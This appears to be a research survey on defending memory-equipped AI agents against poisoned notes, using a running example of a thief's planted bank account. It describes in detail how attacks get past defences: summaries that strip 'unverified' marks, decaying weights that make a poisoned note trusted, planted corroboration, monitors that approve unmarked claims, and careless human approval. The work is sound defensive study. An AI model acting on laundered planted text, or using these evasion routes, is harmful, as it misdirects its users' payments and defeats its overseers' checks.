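The signature on the note is valid, but it only identifies the writer and protects the wording. A summary of finance's register would have an equally valid signature from the same key:

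P(valid signature | number from the thief) = P(valid signature | number from finance) = 1

Evidence that is equally likely in both cases can't help tell them apart. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the number came from a thief should still think it's 10% after checking the signature.

Ouyang and Hou demonstrated the failure with a scripted agent. In one session, it summarized an outside company's document and saved the summary under the user's name. In a later session, it retrieved only the summary and proposed sending an email. The version that relied on signatures labelled the summary as trusted and sent the email. The full MemLineage system had recorded that the summary came from an outside document, and it blocked the email.

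### A warning in the text of the note

The simplest remedy would be for the assistant to write the doubt into the note, for example "unverified: an email gives the account as 9028". *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu) tested how well such a warning works and how long it lasts. In the tests, a language model called a monitor read a short note about an action, then approved or refused it. The 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to company data, were acceptable only with verified authorization.

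One version of the note described the authorization as an unverified claim by a planning agent. Another stated only that the action was authorized. The table shows approval rates for five of the eleven monitors.

| Monitor | No claim of authorization | Claim marked unverified | Claim without the mark | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
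| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When a claim lacked the mark, these monitors treated it almost exactly like a verified one. Mistral-7B and five others also approved most of the marked claims, so the warning mark had little effect on those six monitors.

The shorter note also dropped the statement that the claim came from a planning agent, which may explain part of the effect. When Hu kept that attribution and removed only the status on two outside benchmarks, approval of harmful requests rose by less, from 22.5% to 29.8% on one and from 62.9% to 73.5% on the other. The monitors were small or fairly old models, and stronger ones may approve fewer harmful requests.

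Ordinary processing often removes the mark showing that a note is unverified, even without an attacker. When models shortened notes for storage, they dropped the mark in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Summarizers dropped it in 10% to 13%. Hu then tested a chain in which one model summarized the note, another compressed it for memory and a third decided whether to approve an action. Approval of risky actions rose from at most 5% with the mark intact to 57% to 81% after the chain.

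However, while the mark was in place, the monitors in this chain also refused 47% to 100% of the safe requests, and after the chain they refused none of them. The mark had made the monitors more likely to refuse any request, without helping them distinguish risky requests from safe ones.

A better summarizer helped only a little. It kept the warning's wording in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but the two monitors tested still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries typically stated the authorization as the main point and put the doubt in a separate sentence at the end, where its connection to the claim was no longer clear. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims was also unreliable. Some models still accepted such claims, and others began to refuse legitimate requests. Hu concludes that a claim's status should be attached to it as structured data. The host can store this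 data in a field the model cannot edit, but it then needs a rule for filling in that field when the model writes something new.

### Three rules for labelling a new note

Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *ClawMMU*, borrow their rule from the hardware that protects a computer's memory, which checks the permissions on a block of memory without examining its contents. Their design gives every item of an agent's memory a label with four parts:

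- owner: who produced the item;
- scope: which tasks and sessions may use it;
- origins: which earlier items it came from;
- authority: what it may justify.

The lowest level of authority is Evidence, which the model may read but which cannot justify an action. The highest is Policy, for content that the owner has approved. A derived note gets the lowest authority among its inputs, and the model itself counts as an input at the lowest level, because planted text can influence whatever it writes:

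level(note) = min(level(input 1), …, level(input *n*), Evidence) = Evidence

Everything the model writes is therefore labeled Evidence, even an accurate summary of finance's register. This rule is stricter than the three-level order used so far, which puts agent-written text above outside text. It also makes it very hard to raise a text's authority level by having the model rewrite it, because the model's note gets the same label whichever inputs influenced it.

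The host still needs the list of origins so it can later withdraw trust from a source. Each item has a counter that starts at 0, and the assistant's note records the value of the email's counter when the note was written. When finance reports the fraud, the email's counter goes up to 1. The next time the note comes up, the recorded 0 no longer matches the current 1, so the host stops trusting the stored label and treats the note as newly arrived content. The same check covers copies in caches, search indexes and old backups, so nobody has to find and delete them. Hu and colleagues have designed ClawMMU but have not yet built it or measured how well it works.

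MemLineage tries to preserve more of the memory's usefulness by estimating which inputs mattered. It keeps a graph with an arrow from memory *p* to memory *c* if *p* was in the prompt when the model wrote *c*. Each arrow has a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1 for how strongly *p* influenced *c*. Levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside material, so a higher number is worse:

trust(*c*) = the maximum of trust(*p*) over all *p* with *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ

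The system ignores any source whose weight does not exceed the threshold τ. If no source exceeds it, the new note counts as trusted.

Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to set the weights. The simplest gives everything in the prompt a weight of 1, which turns the formula into the lowest-level rule. Another uses a second language model to score each source, so that an email that was in the prompt but had no effect on the note need not lower the note's trust level. The last measures the model's internal attention to each source, which requires access that commercial services rarely give.

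TMA-NM, Louck's design, labels each memory by the channel it arrived through. Text derived from an outside source keeps the outside label however often the agent rewrites it. The agent may use a memory it wrote from trusted material to inform an answer, but not to justify an action.

The next table applies the three rules to summaries the accounts assistant might write, assuming the host has already labelled the register entry as trusted.

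| What the assistant summarizes | ClawMMU | MemLineage | TMA-NM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief's email | Evidence | Untrusted, if the email's weight exceeds τ | Untrusted |
| The register entry | Evidence | Trusted | May inform answers only |
| The register entry, with the thief's email elsewhere in the prompt | Evidence | Untrusted with equal weights; trusted if the scoring model finds that only the entry had influence | Untrusted, if the host counts the email as a source |

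Only MemLineage lets a summary of trusted records justify a payment. In return, the company has to rely on the weights.

### How a threshold can lose the trail

MemLineage guarantees that if every arrow on a path from an untrusted memory has a weight above τ, the note at the end of the path is also untrusted. At each step of the proof, if a note is untrusted and the next arrow's weight exceeds τ, the maximum for the next note includes the untrusted level. The guarantee doesn't hold for a path if any arrow on it has a weight of τ or less.

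Ouyang and Hou worked through a case in which the scoring model becomes less sure at each step. The weight at step *k* is

*w*ₖ = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

| Step | Weight | Label of the new note with τ = 0.30 | Label of the new note with τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 2 | 0.63 | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 3 | 0.44 | Untrusted | Trusted |
| 4 | 0.31 | Untrusted | Trusted |
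| 5 | 0.22 | Trusted | Trusted |

With a threshold of 0.30, the fifth summary of the thief's email becomes a trusted memory, because its weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. Raising the threshold makes this happen after fewer summaries, even though a higher threshold sounds stricter. A designer who tested only one summary would find a weight of 0.90 and might choose a threshold of 0.50, which fails at the third summary.

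These weights come from a script, and a real scoring model may behave differently. Each weight compares a note only with its immediate source, so a nearly word-for-word copy should score high even at the fifth step. But if the scoring model detects a real influence 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will detect every link in a five-step trail only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

An attacker can also try to keep the score low. In one of Ouyang and Hou's scripted cases, an outside source had a weight of 0.20 alongside trusted sources with high weights. With τ at 0.30, the harmful action went ahead. An action also went ahead when the agent saved a note with no recorded source.

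Stricter settings stopped the harmful actions in these cases. One setting blocks any sensitive action that relies on a memory without recorded sources, but it also blocked a harmless instruction that the user had saved directly, because such a memory has no earlier source. Users would have to confirm these instructions again or link them to a trusted record.

The main MemLineage results avoid the scoring problem because they use equal weights. With those weights, none of the three types of scripted attack succeeded. In trials of the summarized document with live models, GPT-5.3 Codex made the sensitive call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. GPT-5.4 mini made it in 2 of 10 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rates under MemLineage could still be as high as 16% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.2 never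 made the call, even without a defence.

### What Louck proved

Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise an item's authority without the consent of anyone entitled to raise it. Let *D*(*x*) be the authority that the defence gives to item *x*, and let *g* be any series of changes available to the attacker. The defence is malleable if, for some *x* and *g*,

*D*(*g*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*)

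The changes are a summary by the agent, an echo through a trusted tool, and several planted items that appear to confirm one another. In plain words, Louck's three results are:

- A defence is malleable and can allow an unsafe action if it decides from an item's content, or from a link to its source that depends on the content.
- If the system does not record the origin when it writes the memory, an unsafe action is possible.
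- If authority depends on the recorded origin, and only independent trusted parties or a fresh approval by the user can raise it, no unsafe action is possible.

A program called TLC checked these statements by working through every state of a small model that had room for three memories, allowed at most two sessions and required two independent confirmations. For the first result, it found that the defence fails when the agent stores outside text, paraphrases it and then acts on it. For the third, it examined all 3,270 reachable states and found no violation.

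Real agents have far more than three memories. To extend the third result to larger systems, Louck defined a condition that includes safety and used TLC to check that, from every state in the small model that meets the condition, any single step leads to a state that also meets it. Louck then argued by hand that this holds for any number of memories and sessions, because the reasoning about each step doesn't depend on how many there are. No complete machine-checked proof exists for systems of unlimited size.

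Safety also depends on correct origin labels. The proof rests on the assumption that paraphrasing can change a memory's text and its link to a source but never its recorded origin. It therefore shows that the rule is safe if the host applies it correctly, but not that a host can always tell where a new note came from. Louck acknowledges part of this difficulty. A language model might assemble an account number from several fragments in its prompt, and a host that tracks only whole items may not be able to trace the result.

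Although Louck's theorem uses the word "necessary", the second result shows only that this model becomes unsafe without recorded origins. It does not rule out other designs that are safe without them.

### Where the two designs disagree

Louck criticizes MemLineage because an attacker could manipulate its scoring model, a weakness that Ouyang and Hou admit. This criticism does not apply to the equal weights in their main tests, because the host records what was in the prompt and no wording can lower a weight. Louck's first result covers links that an attacker can break by rewriting the text, so it does not cover a complete record kept by the host.

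Louck's experiments also leave the question open because they assume that a summary breaks the link to its source. The success rate of the summary attacks therefore measures how often models act once the link is gone, not how often an attacker could remove it. The experiments also show why a designer might let a lineage system trust notes with unclear sources. Refusing such notes reduced how often legitimate actions that relied on them went ahead, from 100% to 0%.

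Louck also claims that MemLineage never lets legitimate outside information justify an action. That conflicts with Ouyang and Hou's description, in which the system can refer a blocked call to the user instead of refusing it. TMA-NM has a similar option, and also lets independent trusted sources confirm the value without involving the user.

The designs may be more similar in practice than this dispute suggests. Louck writes that a lineage system that tied authority firmly to origin would be a version of TMA-NM, and MemLineage with equal weights comes close to that. The main choice is whether to let a model's estimate remove a source from the record. Allowing this keeps more notes usable but makes the estimate part of the trusted computing base.

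### When most of the memory becomes untrusted

The lowest-level rule becomes expensive as an agent keeps combining its memories. Suppose that 10% of them are untrusted, and that the agent replaces its memories with summaries, each based on three memories chosen at random. If *u* is the untrusted share before a round of summaries, the share afterwards is

*u*′ = 1 − (1 − *u*)³

The untrusted share rises from 10% to 27% after one round, 61% after two and 94% after three. A real agent combines related memories rather than random ones, so the share may rise more slowly.

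The agent can still use untrusted memories to answer questions, but it can't do much else with them. Similarly, in AuthMem-Bench, giving every memory the most restrictive label blocked nearly all legitimate actions. ClawMMU's rule for standing permissions would also be inconvenient. Under that rule, a permission to pay the rent every month applies only if no untrusted content has entered the context in which the agent proposes the payment. An agent that had just read an outside email would have to ask before paying, unless the host started the payment as a separate task.

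Checking individual values recovers some of the lost usefulness. Ouyang and Hou scripted 13 legitimate actions, including bank transfers and emails, in which the prompt also contained untrusted text. None of the actions went through under a rule that blocked every sensitive action in such a prompt. Nine went through under a rule that checked where each important value came from, in some cases after it replaced the attacker's value with one from a trusted record. This second rule let none of the attacker's values through, but it still blocked an action if untrusted text was the only source for an important value.

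### Labels for single memories

Another remedy is to label each memory by its own sources instead of giving one label to a whole conversation. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose this as part of an operating system for agents. Their labels combine trust with secrecy, and their example is a conversation with three sources:

| Source | Trust | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| A preference that the user stated | Trusted | Public |
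| A private email | Trusted | Secret |
| An excerpt from a web page | Untrusted | Public |
| One label for the whole conversation | Untrusted | Secret |

With a single label, the user's preference can no longer justify an action and is treated as too secret to share, although neither restriction applied to it before. AgentKernel instead divides the conversation into segments with known sources and picks out possible memories. For each memory, it looks for supporting segments and assigns the least restrictive label they allow. A memory of the user's preference then keeps the user's label, whatever was on the web page.

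Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this is less safe than using one label for the whole conversation. A single label can't miss an untrusted source, whereas the accuracy of the finer label depends on how the text is divided into segments. An attacker could write an email that imitates or quotes the company's payment policy, so that the system attributes the attacker's sentence to the policy and gives it too high a label.

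A source can also influence a memory without supporting any part of it. Suppose an email causes the model to leave "confirm every change of bank by phone" out of its summary of the payment policy. The policy supports every sentence that remains, so the summary gets the policy's label, even though the email caused the omission. A rule that bases the label on everything in the prompt would mark the summary as untrusted.

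Zou and colleagues try to limit the damage from wrong labels by setting, before each tool runs, which files and network addresses it may reach. This would help against a tool that tried to copy documents to a stranger's server, but it would not stop the payment to account 9028 if the tool pays either account through the company's own bank.

### A ceiling on trust scores

Some memory systems don't use fixed levels, but estimate from the content how far to trust a claim. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* found that confidently worded false claims earn high trust under such a scheme. A ceiling based on provenance prevents the wording from raising trust too far:

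trust(*m*) = min(content score of *m*, ceiling for the origin of *m*)

Suppose the thief's email gets a content score of 0.95 because it is clear and specific, but the ceiling for outside email is 0.30. Its trust is then 0.30. A garbled entry from finance with a content score of 0.40 and a ceiling of 1 has a trust of 0.40. A low content score can reduce trust in a record, but a high one can't raise an outside claim above its ceiling.

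A summary should also have the lowest ceiling among its sources. If the host instead gave every agent-written note a ceiling of 0.80, the email's content could go from 0.30 to 0.80 just because the assistant had summarized it. Even with the right ceiling, a trust score affects only how much weight the agent gives to a claim. Finance might be fairly sure that an email is genuine and still not want its sender to choose where the money goes.

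### Raising a label deliberately

If labels could only be lowered, the system could never use the honest supplier's new account. It therefore needs endorsement, an explicit step in which someone entitled to do so raises an item's authority. In ClawMMU, only the owner can do this, either directly or by approving it in advance.

Louck takes two conditions for endorsement from the theory of information flow. Someone who controls only untrusted data must not be able to cause a rise in authority, and only a party already trusted for that data may raise it. An outside email containing the words "verified by finance" is therefore still treated as an outside email. Ten planted notes with the same account number count for no more than one. Two company services that draw on the same database also count as one confirmation, because an error in that database would appear in both.

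An endorsement should cover only what was checked. If finance phones the honest supplier and confirms the new account, the host can create a new record containing only the account number, with finance as its source. Endorsing the whole summary of the supplier's email would also endorse anything else in it, such as a new contact address that nobody checked. The new record should still link to the email, so that the company can find the email if the confirmation turns out to be wrong.

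Yan's study of individual approvals suggests that people who must approve many summaries will not read them all carefully. Often, though, nobody has to endorse the summary. The assistant can treat its note about 9028 as a reason to look up the supplier, then take the account number, 4471, from finance's register. That number has the register's label, and the note remains untrusted.

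## Checking authority before an action

The model can put 9028 in the payment call even after the assistant has found 4471 in finance's register. The action gate is the host's last chance to stop this. It checks the call after the model proposes it and before the tool runs.

Popular software for building agents leaves this check to the developer. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the agent toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All of them let a developer choose which tools the model may call, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy. At most they check the format, which would not stop a payment to a thief's correctly formatted account number.

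In one test, a scripted model output contained a request to change a shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change, but Mellafe Zuvic's gate, ScopeGate, blocked it because the attacker's account was not on a list the operator had written. ScopeGate also requires a listed tool, an amount below a ceiling and, for some tools, a key that prevents accidental repeats. If the gate hits an error, it blocks the call. An early version accepted "not a number" as an amount because the comparison with the ceiling did not catch it.

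For payments to known suppliers, a list may be the best gate available. If the list is finance's register, 4471 passes and 9028 fails, and nobody has to trace where either number came from. Mellafe Zuvic adds the condition that no entry may come from a model's output. But agents also handle values that nobody can list in advance, such as a new customer's email address, and checking those requires other evidence.

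### TMA-NM's check, line by line

Louck's design, TMA-NM, uses the origin labels of the memories a value came from. The table shows the result of applying the TMA-NM algorithm to the payment the assistant proposed.

| Line | Rule | Payment to 9028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the security-relevant value *v* from the call | *v* is the account, 9028 |
| 2 | Find *U*, the retrieved untrusted items that push *v* | The assistant's note and the invoice text |
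| 3 | If *U* is empty, allow the action | *U* has two items, so the check continues |
| 4 | Find *C*, the independent trusted principals that vouch for *v* | None, since the register lists 4471 |
| 5 | If *C* has at least two members, allow the action | It has none |
| 6 | If the user has given a fresh approval for exactly this action, use it up and allow the action | The employee asked to pay the supplier and never mentioned 9028 |
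| 7 | Otherwise refuse | The gate refuses the payment |

After a refusal, the host can ask the user to confirm the action. The approval covers one combination of tool, value and amount, and includes a time and a single-use number. If the account changes between the approval and the payment, the approval no longer matches. The single-use number prevents anyone from reusing the approval for a second payment.

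Suppose instead that the supplier really has changed banks. Finance enters 9028 in the register, and the bank's registry confirms that the account belongs to the supplier. *C* now has two members, and the payment goes ahead without a question.

Line 6 is too permissive for this company. If the employee clicks "confirm", the gate allows a payment to 9028 even though the register lists a different account. Only finance may change a supplier's account, so the gate should accept approval for bank details only from finance.

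Line 2 is hard to apply when a trusted and an untrusted source contain the same value. If the thief plants a note with the correct number, 4471, the algorithm, read literally, finds an untrusted item behind that number and only one principal, the register, that supports it. The host then has to seek confirmation for an ordinary payment. Louck writes that a value from a trusted tool needs no confirmation, but to apply that exception, the gate must determine whether the model took 4471 from the register or from the note, and it can't do so from the digits alone.

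### A benchmark by the defence's author

Louck compared TMA-NM with three other kinds of defence on eight models from six vendors. The scenarios covered 12 fields, such as payroll and healthcare. In a direct attack, the agent retrieves the attacker's text unchanged. In a laundered attack, the text passes through a summary or a trusted tool, or the attacker plants several notes that appear to confirm one another.

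| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed, with two trusted sources | Legitimate actions run without asking, with no trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage, in the style of MemLineage | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Capability labels, in the style of CaMeL and FIDES | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
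| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

None of 192 attempts of each type succeeded against TMA-NM, so the true success rate in these scenarios is probably below 2%. But Louck wrote the scenarios, the attacks and the rival versions, and the rivals' figures depend heavily on how he built them. The capability version treats everything in long-term memory as trusted, so its results match those of no defence. Jiang and colleagues object that this does not show every deployment of CaMeL or FIDES would fail. The lineage figure depends on Louck's assumption that a summary breaks the link to its source.

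Louck responds that each rival defence was given its most favourable assumptions, such as a clean memory or perfect links. But a defence that assumes a clean memory can't pass a test of poisoned memory, so the 68% mainly shows what happens if a company adds long-term memory to such a system without labelling anything.

The results for a language model that judges each memory are more informative because Louck tested it across the whole range of settings. On three models, the setting that stopped every laundered attack also blocked every legitimate action. At settings that allowed all legitimate actions, at least 25.9% of the attacks succeeded. These results fit the argument that a well-written false note can look like a true one.

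Louck also rebuilt four published attacks, including Trojan Hippo, the planted email that stays inactive until private information appears. They succeeded in 38.2% of trials without a defence and in none of 1,152 with TMA-NM. In another test, he removed parts of TMA-NM one at a time. Without origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as they did with no defence. Without the route through corroboration, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%, so corroboration helps the system complete tasks rather than block attacks. The benchmark supplied the corroborating sources, and Louck leaves open how often a real company would have two independent sources for a routine action.

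### Keeping untrusted text from the deciding model

With TMA-NM, the model that chooses actions still reads the thief's note, and the gate then checks the action it chooses. Other designs keep the note away from that model. Jiang and colleagues trace this idea to the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison described in 2023. In that pattern, one model plans and calls tools, while a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. The planning model can refer to the second model's results without reading them.

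In 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed CaMeL, which attaches capabilities to values. A capability is a record that limits how the system may use a value. Code checks the capabilities before a tool call and can ask the user to approve the call. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues published the same year, tracks labels through the agent's work and hides selected tool results from the planner. It can also let an isolated model answer a question about hidden text in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which limits how much the planner learns from the text.

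Early results for usefulness were poor in some settings. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed even fewer tasks than PACT, the argument-by-argument check. Jiang and colleagues also cite AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing tasks, on which CaMeL completed no tasks in an automated test. A plan made before the agent has read anything is probably a poor fit for such tasks.

PerMIT applies the idea to memory, and lets the main model change its plan as people approve information. Suppose the employee types a request to pay the supplier:

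1. The main model asks for the supplier's account and receives a handle, an arbitrary reference such as "item 3".
2. The second model, called the quarantined reader, searches the untrusted memory and finds 9028. The main model would have received the same handle if the reader had found nothing.
3. The main model calls the payment tool with the handle in place of an account number.
4. The gate looks up the handle and displays 9028, its source, its untrusted label and the employee's request.
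5. If the employee accepts, the payment tool receives exactly the characters on the screen. If not, the payment does not run.

PerMIT's guarantee about the values in sensitive calls rests on the last two steps. Jiang and colleagues also prove that hidden text can't steer the main model in some other way. Let *D*(ρ) be everything the gate displayed during a run ρ, together with the decisions, and let *B*(ρ) be the main model's operations, tool calls and replies. Take two runs with the same starting point, typed requests, schedule and random choices, but different untrusted memories. Then

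*D*(ρ₁) = *D*(ρ₂) ⇒ *B*(ρ₁) = *B*(ρ₂)

If the thief's email changes what the assistant does, something on the approval screen must change too. The proof assumes that labels show the true sources, that nobody alters stored entries and that the screen displays the data faithfully. Lean 4, a program that verifies proofs, confirmed the theorems for the core system with one user.

A correct proof does not guarantee correct code. One of Trojan Hippo's defences, a rule that blocks an agent from sending after it has read email, also comes with a proof. When Jiang and colleagues ran the supplied code with the model GLM-5, 2 of 20 attacks succeeded under each of two types of memory. One search tool had recorded the contact with untrusted text in a place that the sending check did not read.

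The next table compares PerMIT with an undefended agent that searches past conversations. The utility figures are averages over seven kinds of ordinary task from the Trojan Hippo benchmark.

| Model | No defence: utility | No defence: attacks that succeeded | PerMIT utility, always-correct approver | PerMIT utility, model approves its own requests | PerMIT utility, small model approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
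| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 0% | 97% | 93% | 83% |
| GLM-5 | 73% | 10% | 93% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 80% | 91% | 91% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 20% | 89% | 83% | 84% |

No attack succeeded with any of these approvers. The gains for three of the models don't show that a gate improves an agent, because PerMIT also replaces ordinary memory search with code that the reader writes to go through the entries. GPT-5.4, which already did almost everything right with ordinary search, lost 10 points even when every approval was correct.

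### Tokens and the use of a permission

The company has given its assistant permission to use the payment tool, and that permission covers both 9028 and 4471. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) replaces such standing permission with capability tokens, short-lived signed permits that a policy engine issues one request at a time. Each token specifies the agent, session, action, resource, declared purpose, expiry time and maximum number of calls. In the paper's banking example, the agent must have permission to check the balance before it gets a token, which allows one transfer and expires after 30 seconds. A gateway checks the token again just before the tool runs.

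The declared purpose adds limited protection because the model supplies it. A model misled by the thief's note would declare "pay bill", which is a permitted purpose. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao therefore add a check that rejects the recipient if it came only from untrusted content. Their system does not yet keep track of where a value came from between sessions, so it would stop the payment to 9028 only if the policy treated everything the assistant reads from its memory as untrusted.

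On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, it fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4. Some of the remaining attacks aimed only at a text reply. Others used arguments that the policy did not protect, or values from fields that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

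The policies help explain these results. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote them from the benchmark's tools and user tasks and finalized them before the test. A company would have to write its policies before knowing everything its staff will ask for. Progent, a rival system, completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks with GPT-4o, against AgentCap's 78.4%, but its model had to generate the policy during the task, which is harder than using one written in advance from the known tasks.

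An agent can also pass part of its permission to another agent. In AgentCap, the new token keeps the same action and resource, can't last longer or allow more calls than the original, and allows fewer further handovers. The gateway checks every link each time, because someone may have withdrawn a permission earlier in the chain.

Withdrawing a permission is difficult because a list of current permissions isn't enough to determine which ones should remain afterward. In an example from *ResidualAuth*, an organization lets a manager export data, and the manager passes that permission to an agent. In a second version, the organization also gives the agent permission directly. The agent may export the data in both versions, but if the organization withdraws the manager's permission, the agent may still export it only in the second.

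The number of such hidden differences grows quickly with the length of the chain. Suppose an organization gives permission to the first of *N* people and agents, and each gives permission to the next. The organization or any member may also have given permission directly to someone further down the chain, which makes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible shortcuts. None changes who has access today, but each can affect who keeps access after a permission is withdrawn. With 10 members, a complete record needs 45 yes-or-no facts that a list of who currently has access leaves out.

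Models did badly when the record was incomplete. One experiment tested four models on pairs of histories that required opposite answers, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both answers right. With a short extract of events, the models got 0 to 2 of 16 pairs right. When a trusted system also supplied the current decision, they got 15 or 16 right. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right from the full history.

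The researchers also compared advice with enforcement, using Qwen3.6. In each of two sets of 128 trials, the model attempted eight unauthorized actions. The system that only advised the model carried out all eight, and the one with a gate carried out none. The gate did not improve the model's judgement, since the model got no pair right in either set.

### Untrusted text that chooses between valid values

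Suppose the register lists two accounts for the supplier, 4471 for goods and 6203 for refundable deposits. Someone emails the company asking it to pay the supplier's latest invoice "to our deposit account", without giving a number. The assistant looks up the deposit account and proposes a payment to 6203. The number is in the register and comes from finance, so ScopeGate and AgentCap's recipient check would both allow it. TMA-NM looks for untrusted items that lead the assistant to choose 6203. The email does this, but a search for the digits would miss it because the email doesn't contain them.

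The damage is small in this case because the money still goes to the supplier. It would be larger if the email steered the assistant towards another supplier with a similar name. In the IntentFlow tests, a check on origin alone also missed addresses that were genuine but wrong. The agent, rather than planted text, caused those errors, but the gate would receive the same kind of value either way. The results for TMA-NM, PerMIT and AgentCap include no separate test of planted text that steers the agent towards a genuine but wrong value.

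Isolation protects better here. In PerMIT, the sentence about the deposit account can't reach the main model until someone has approved it. A design that lets an isolated model pass on a yes-or-no answer is weaker, because a single answer is enough to choose between two accounts.

The host could also fix the choice before the agent reads any email, for example with a rule that invoices for goods are always paid into the goods account. But then the agent couldn't follow the email even when the supplier has a good reason for the request. An approval screen that shows "deposit account, for an invoice for goods" would let someone from finance decide, but only if they notice the mismatch.

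### Answers without actions and approvals without reading

If the employee asks which account the supplier uses, the assistant may answer 9028. The employee can then make the payment on the bank's website, where the assistant's gate cannot block it. Louck reports that false memories still affected answers at a high rate under every defence he tested, including TMA-NM. He proposes displaying the source next to the answer. SAFE-Mem's filter addresses the problem more directly by removing unsuitable memories before the model answers.

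PerMIT's theorem covers replies as well as tool calls, so unapproved text can't influence an answer except through the approval screen. But once someone has approved a false statement for the model to read, it can affect later answers too, because the theorem concerns where an influence came from and not whether the text is true.

The guarantee about payments assumes that a user who accepts a value intends that exact value for this tool. A person who clicks without reading breaks that assumption. In Yan's study, people had approved most of the unwanted actions that went through. Jiang and colleagues did not test people, but they tested a gate that accepted everything, and attacks succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases, depending on the model.

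That low rate is weak evidence that careless approval is safe. In some cases the reader refused the attack or returned clean text, so nothing harmful reached the gate. Jiang and colleagues also leave open how well attackers might do if they revised their text against a working approver.

A language model that replaces the human approver reads every request, but it makes other mistakes. When the four models in the table reviewed their own requests, they rejected between 9% and 14% of the legitimate ones. Two small models reviewing requests from the same four rejected between 8% and 32%. A larger approver was not always better, and the right choice depended on the main model, so a company would have to test its own combination.

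### Values that the gate cannot trace

TMA-NM reads the exact account number from the payment call, but it must also establish which memories led the model to that number. One of Louck's supporting studies did this by comparing text, and he acknowledges that an attacker could disguise the value to avoid a match. He proposes attaching an unforgeable label to each value as it moves through the system. This helps while ordinary code moves the value, but the label is lost if the model assembles the number from fragments in its own reasoning.

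For sensitive calls, PerMIT checks any account number that the main model writes itself. The number must exactly match something the user typed or approved for that tool; otherwise, the gate requests approval. The drawback is that calculated values never match, so if the assistant adds up three approved invoices, someone has to approve the total as well.

The same weakness appears when untrusted content influences an action without changing a value such as the account number or amount. For example, an email could persuade the assistant to pay today instead of next month. A gate that checks only recipients would not detect this, whereas PerMIT keeps the email from the main model until someone approves it.

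### Corroborators that share a source

Louck counts two principals as independent only if they have different cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no common source of data. TMA-NM records a domain for each principal and rejects confirmations from the same domain.

He tested this on three models by having compromised principals vouch for the attacker's value.

| Compromised principals | Confirmations required | Attacks that succeeded, simple count | Attacks that succeeded, with a check on domains |
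|---|---|---|---|
| One | Two | 0% | 0% |
| Two that share a domain | Two | 67% | 0% |
| Two that are independent | Two | 67% | 67% |
| Two that are independent | Three | 0% | 0% |

The check works if the record of domains is right. Suppose the company's accounting system copies its supplier list from finance's register every night, but an administrator has entered the two as separate domains. If the thief persuades a clerk to change the register, both systems will list 9028 the next morning. TMA-NM will then find two confirmations and send the money without human approval. Louck names such hidden dependencies as the remaining risk.

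Reviewers can also share a source of error. PerMIT can let users share memories, so that once enough users have approved a memory, later users don't need to. Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, the risks of accepting a poisoned memory and of discarding a good one both rose. They recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users.

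### Costs in tasks, questions and delay

The checks themselves take almost no time. TMA-NM decides in 1.3 microseconds, and every step Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured took less than 0.2 milliseconds. A language model that judges each memory takes about two seconds. Any delay the user notices will come from such a model or from waiting for a person.

AgentCap lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks on AgentDojo by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4, and on InjecAgent by 11.7 and 5.9 points. The agent receives the reason for a refusal and can sometimes finish the task another way. Refusals also lower a trust score, and with the default settings three in a row remove all the agent's permissions. This contains a compromised agent, but an attacker could perhaps use it to stop an uncompromised one by planting text that provokes calls AgentCap will refuse.

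In Louck's tests, TMA-NM completed as many tasks as an undefended agent, but it has to ask the user about each untrusted value that lacks enough independent confirmations. Louck suggests requiring two confirmations for routine actions that are easy to reverse, three or more for large payments, and the user's own approval for the most dangerous actions. A small company whose only record of bank accounts is its register would never have two confirmations, so someone would have to confirm every value that came from outside.

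PerMIT generated about one approval request per ordinary check, with 98 to 125 requests over 120 checks for three of the models. Once someone has approved a value for a tool, the agent can reuse it with that tool without another request, so regular payments to the same account soon stop triggering requests about the account. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing approvals reduced the number each user had to give by 38%.

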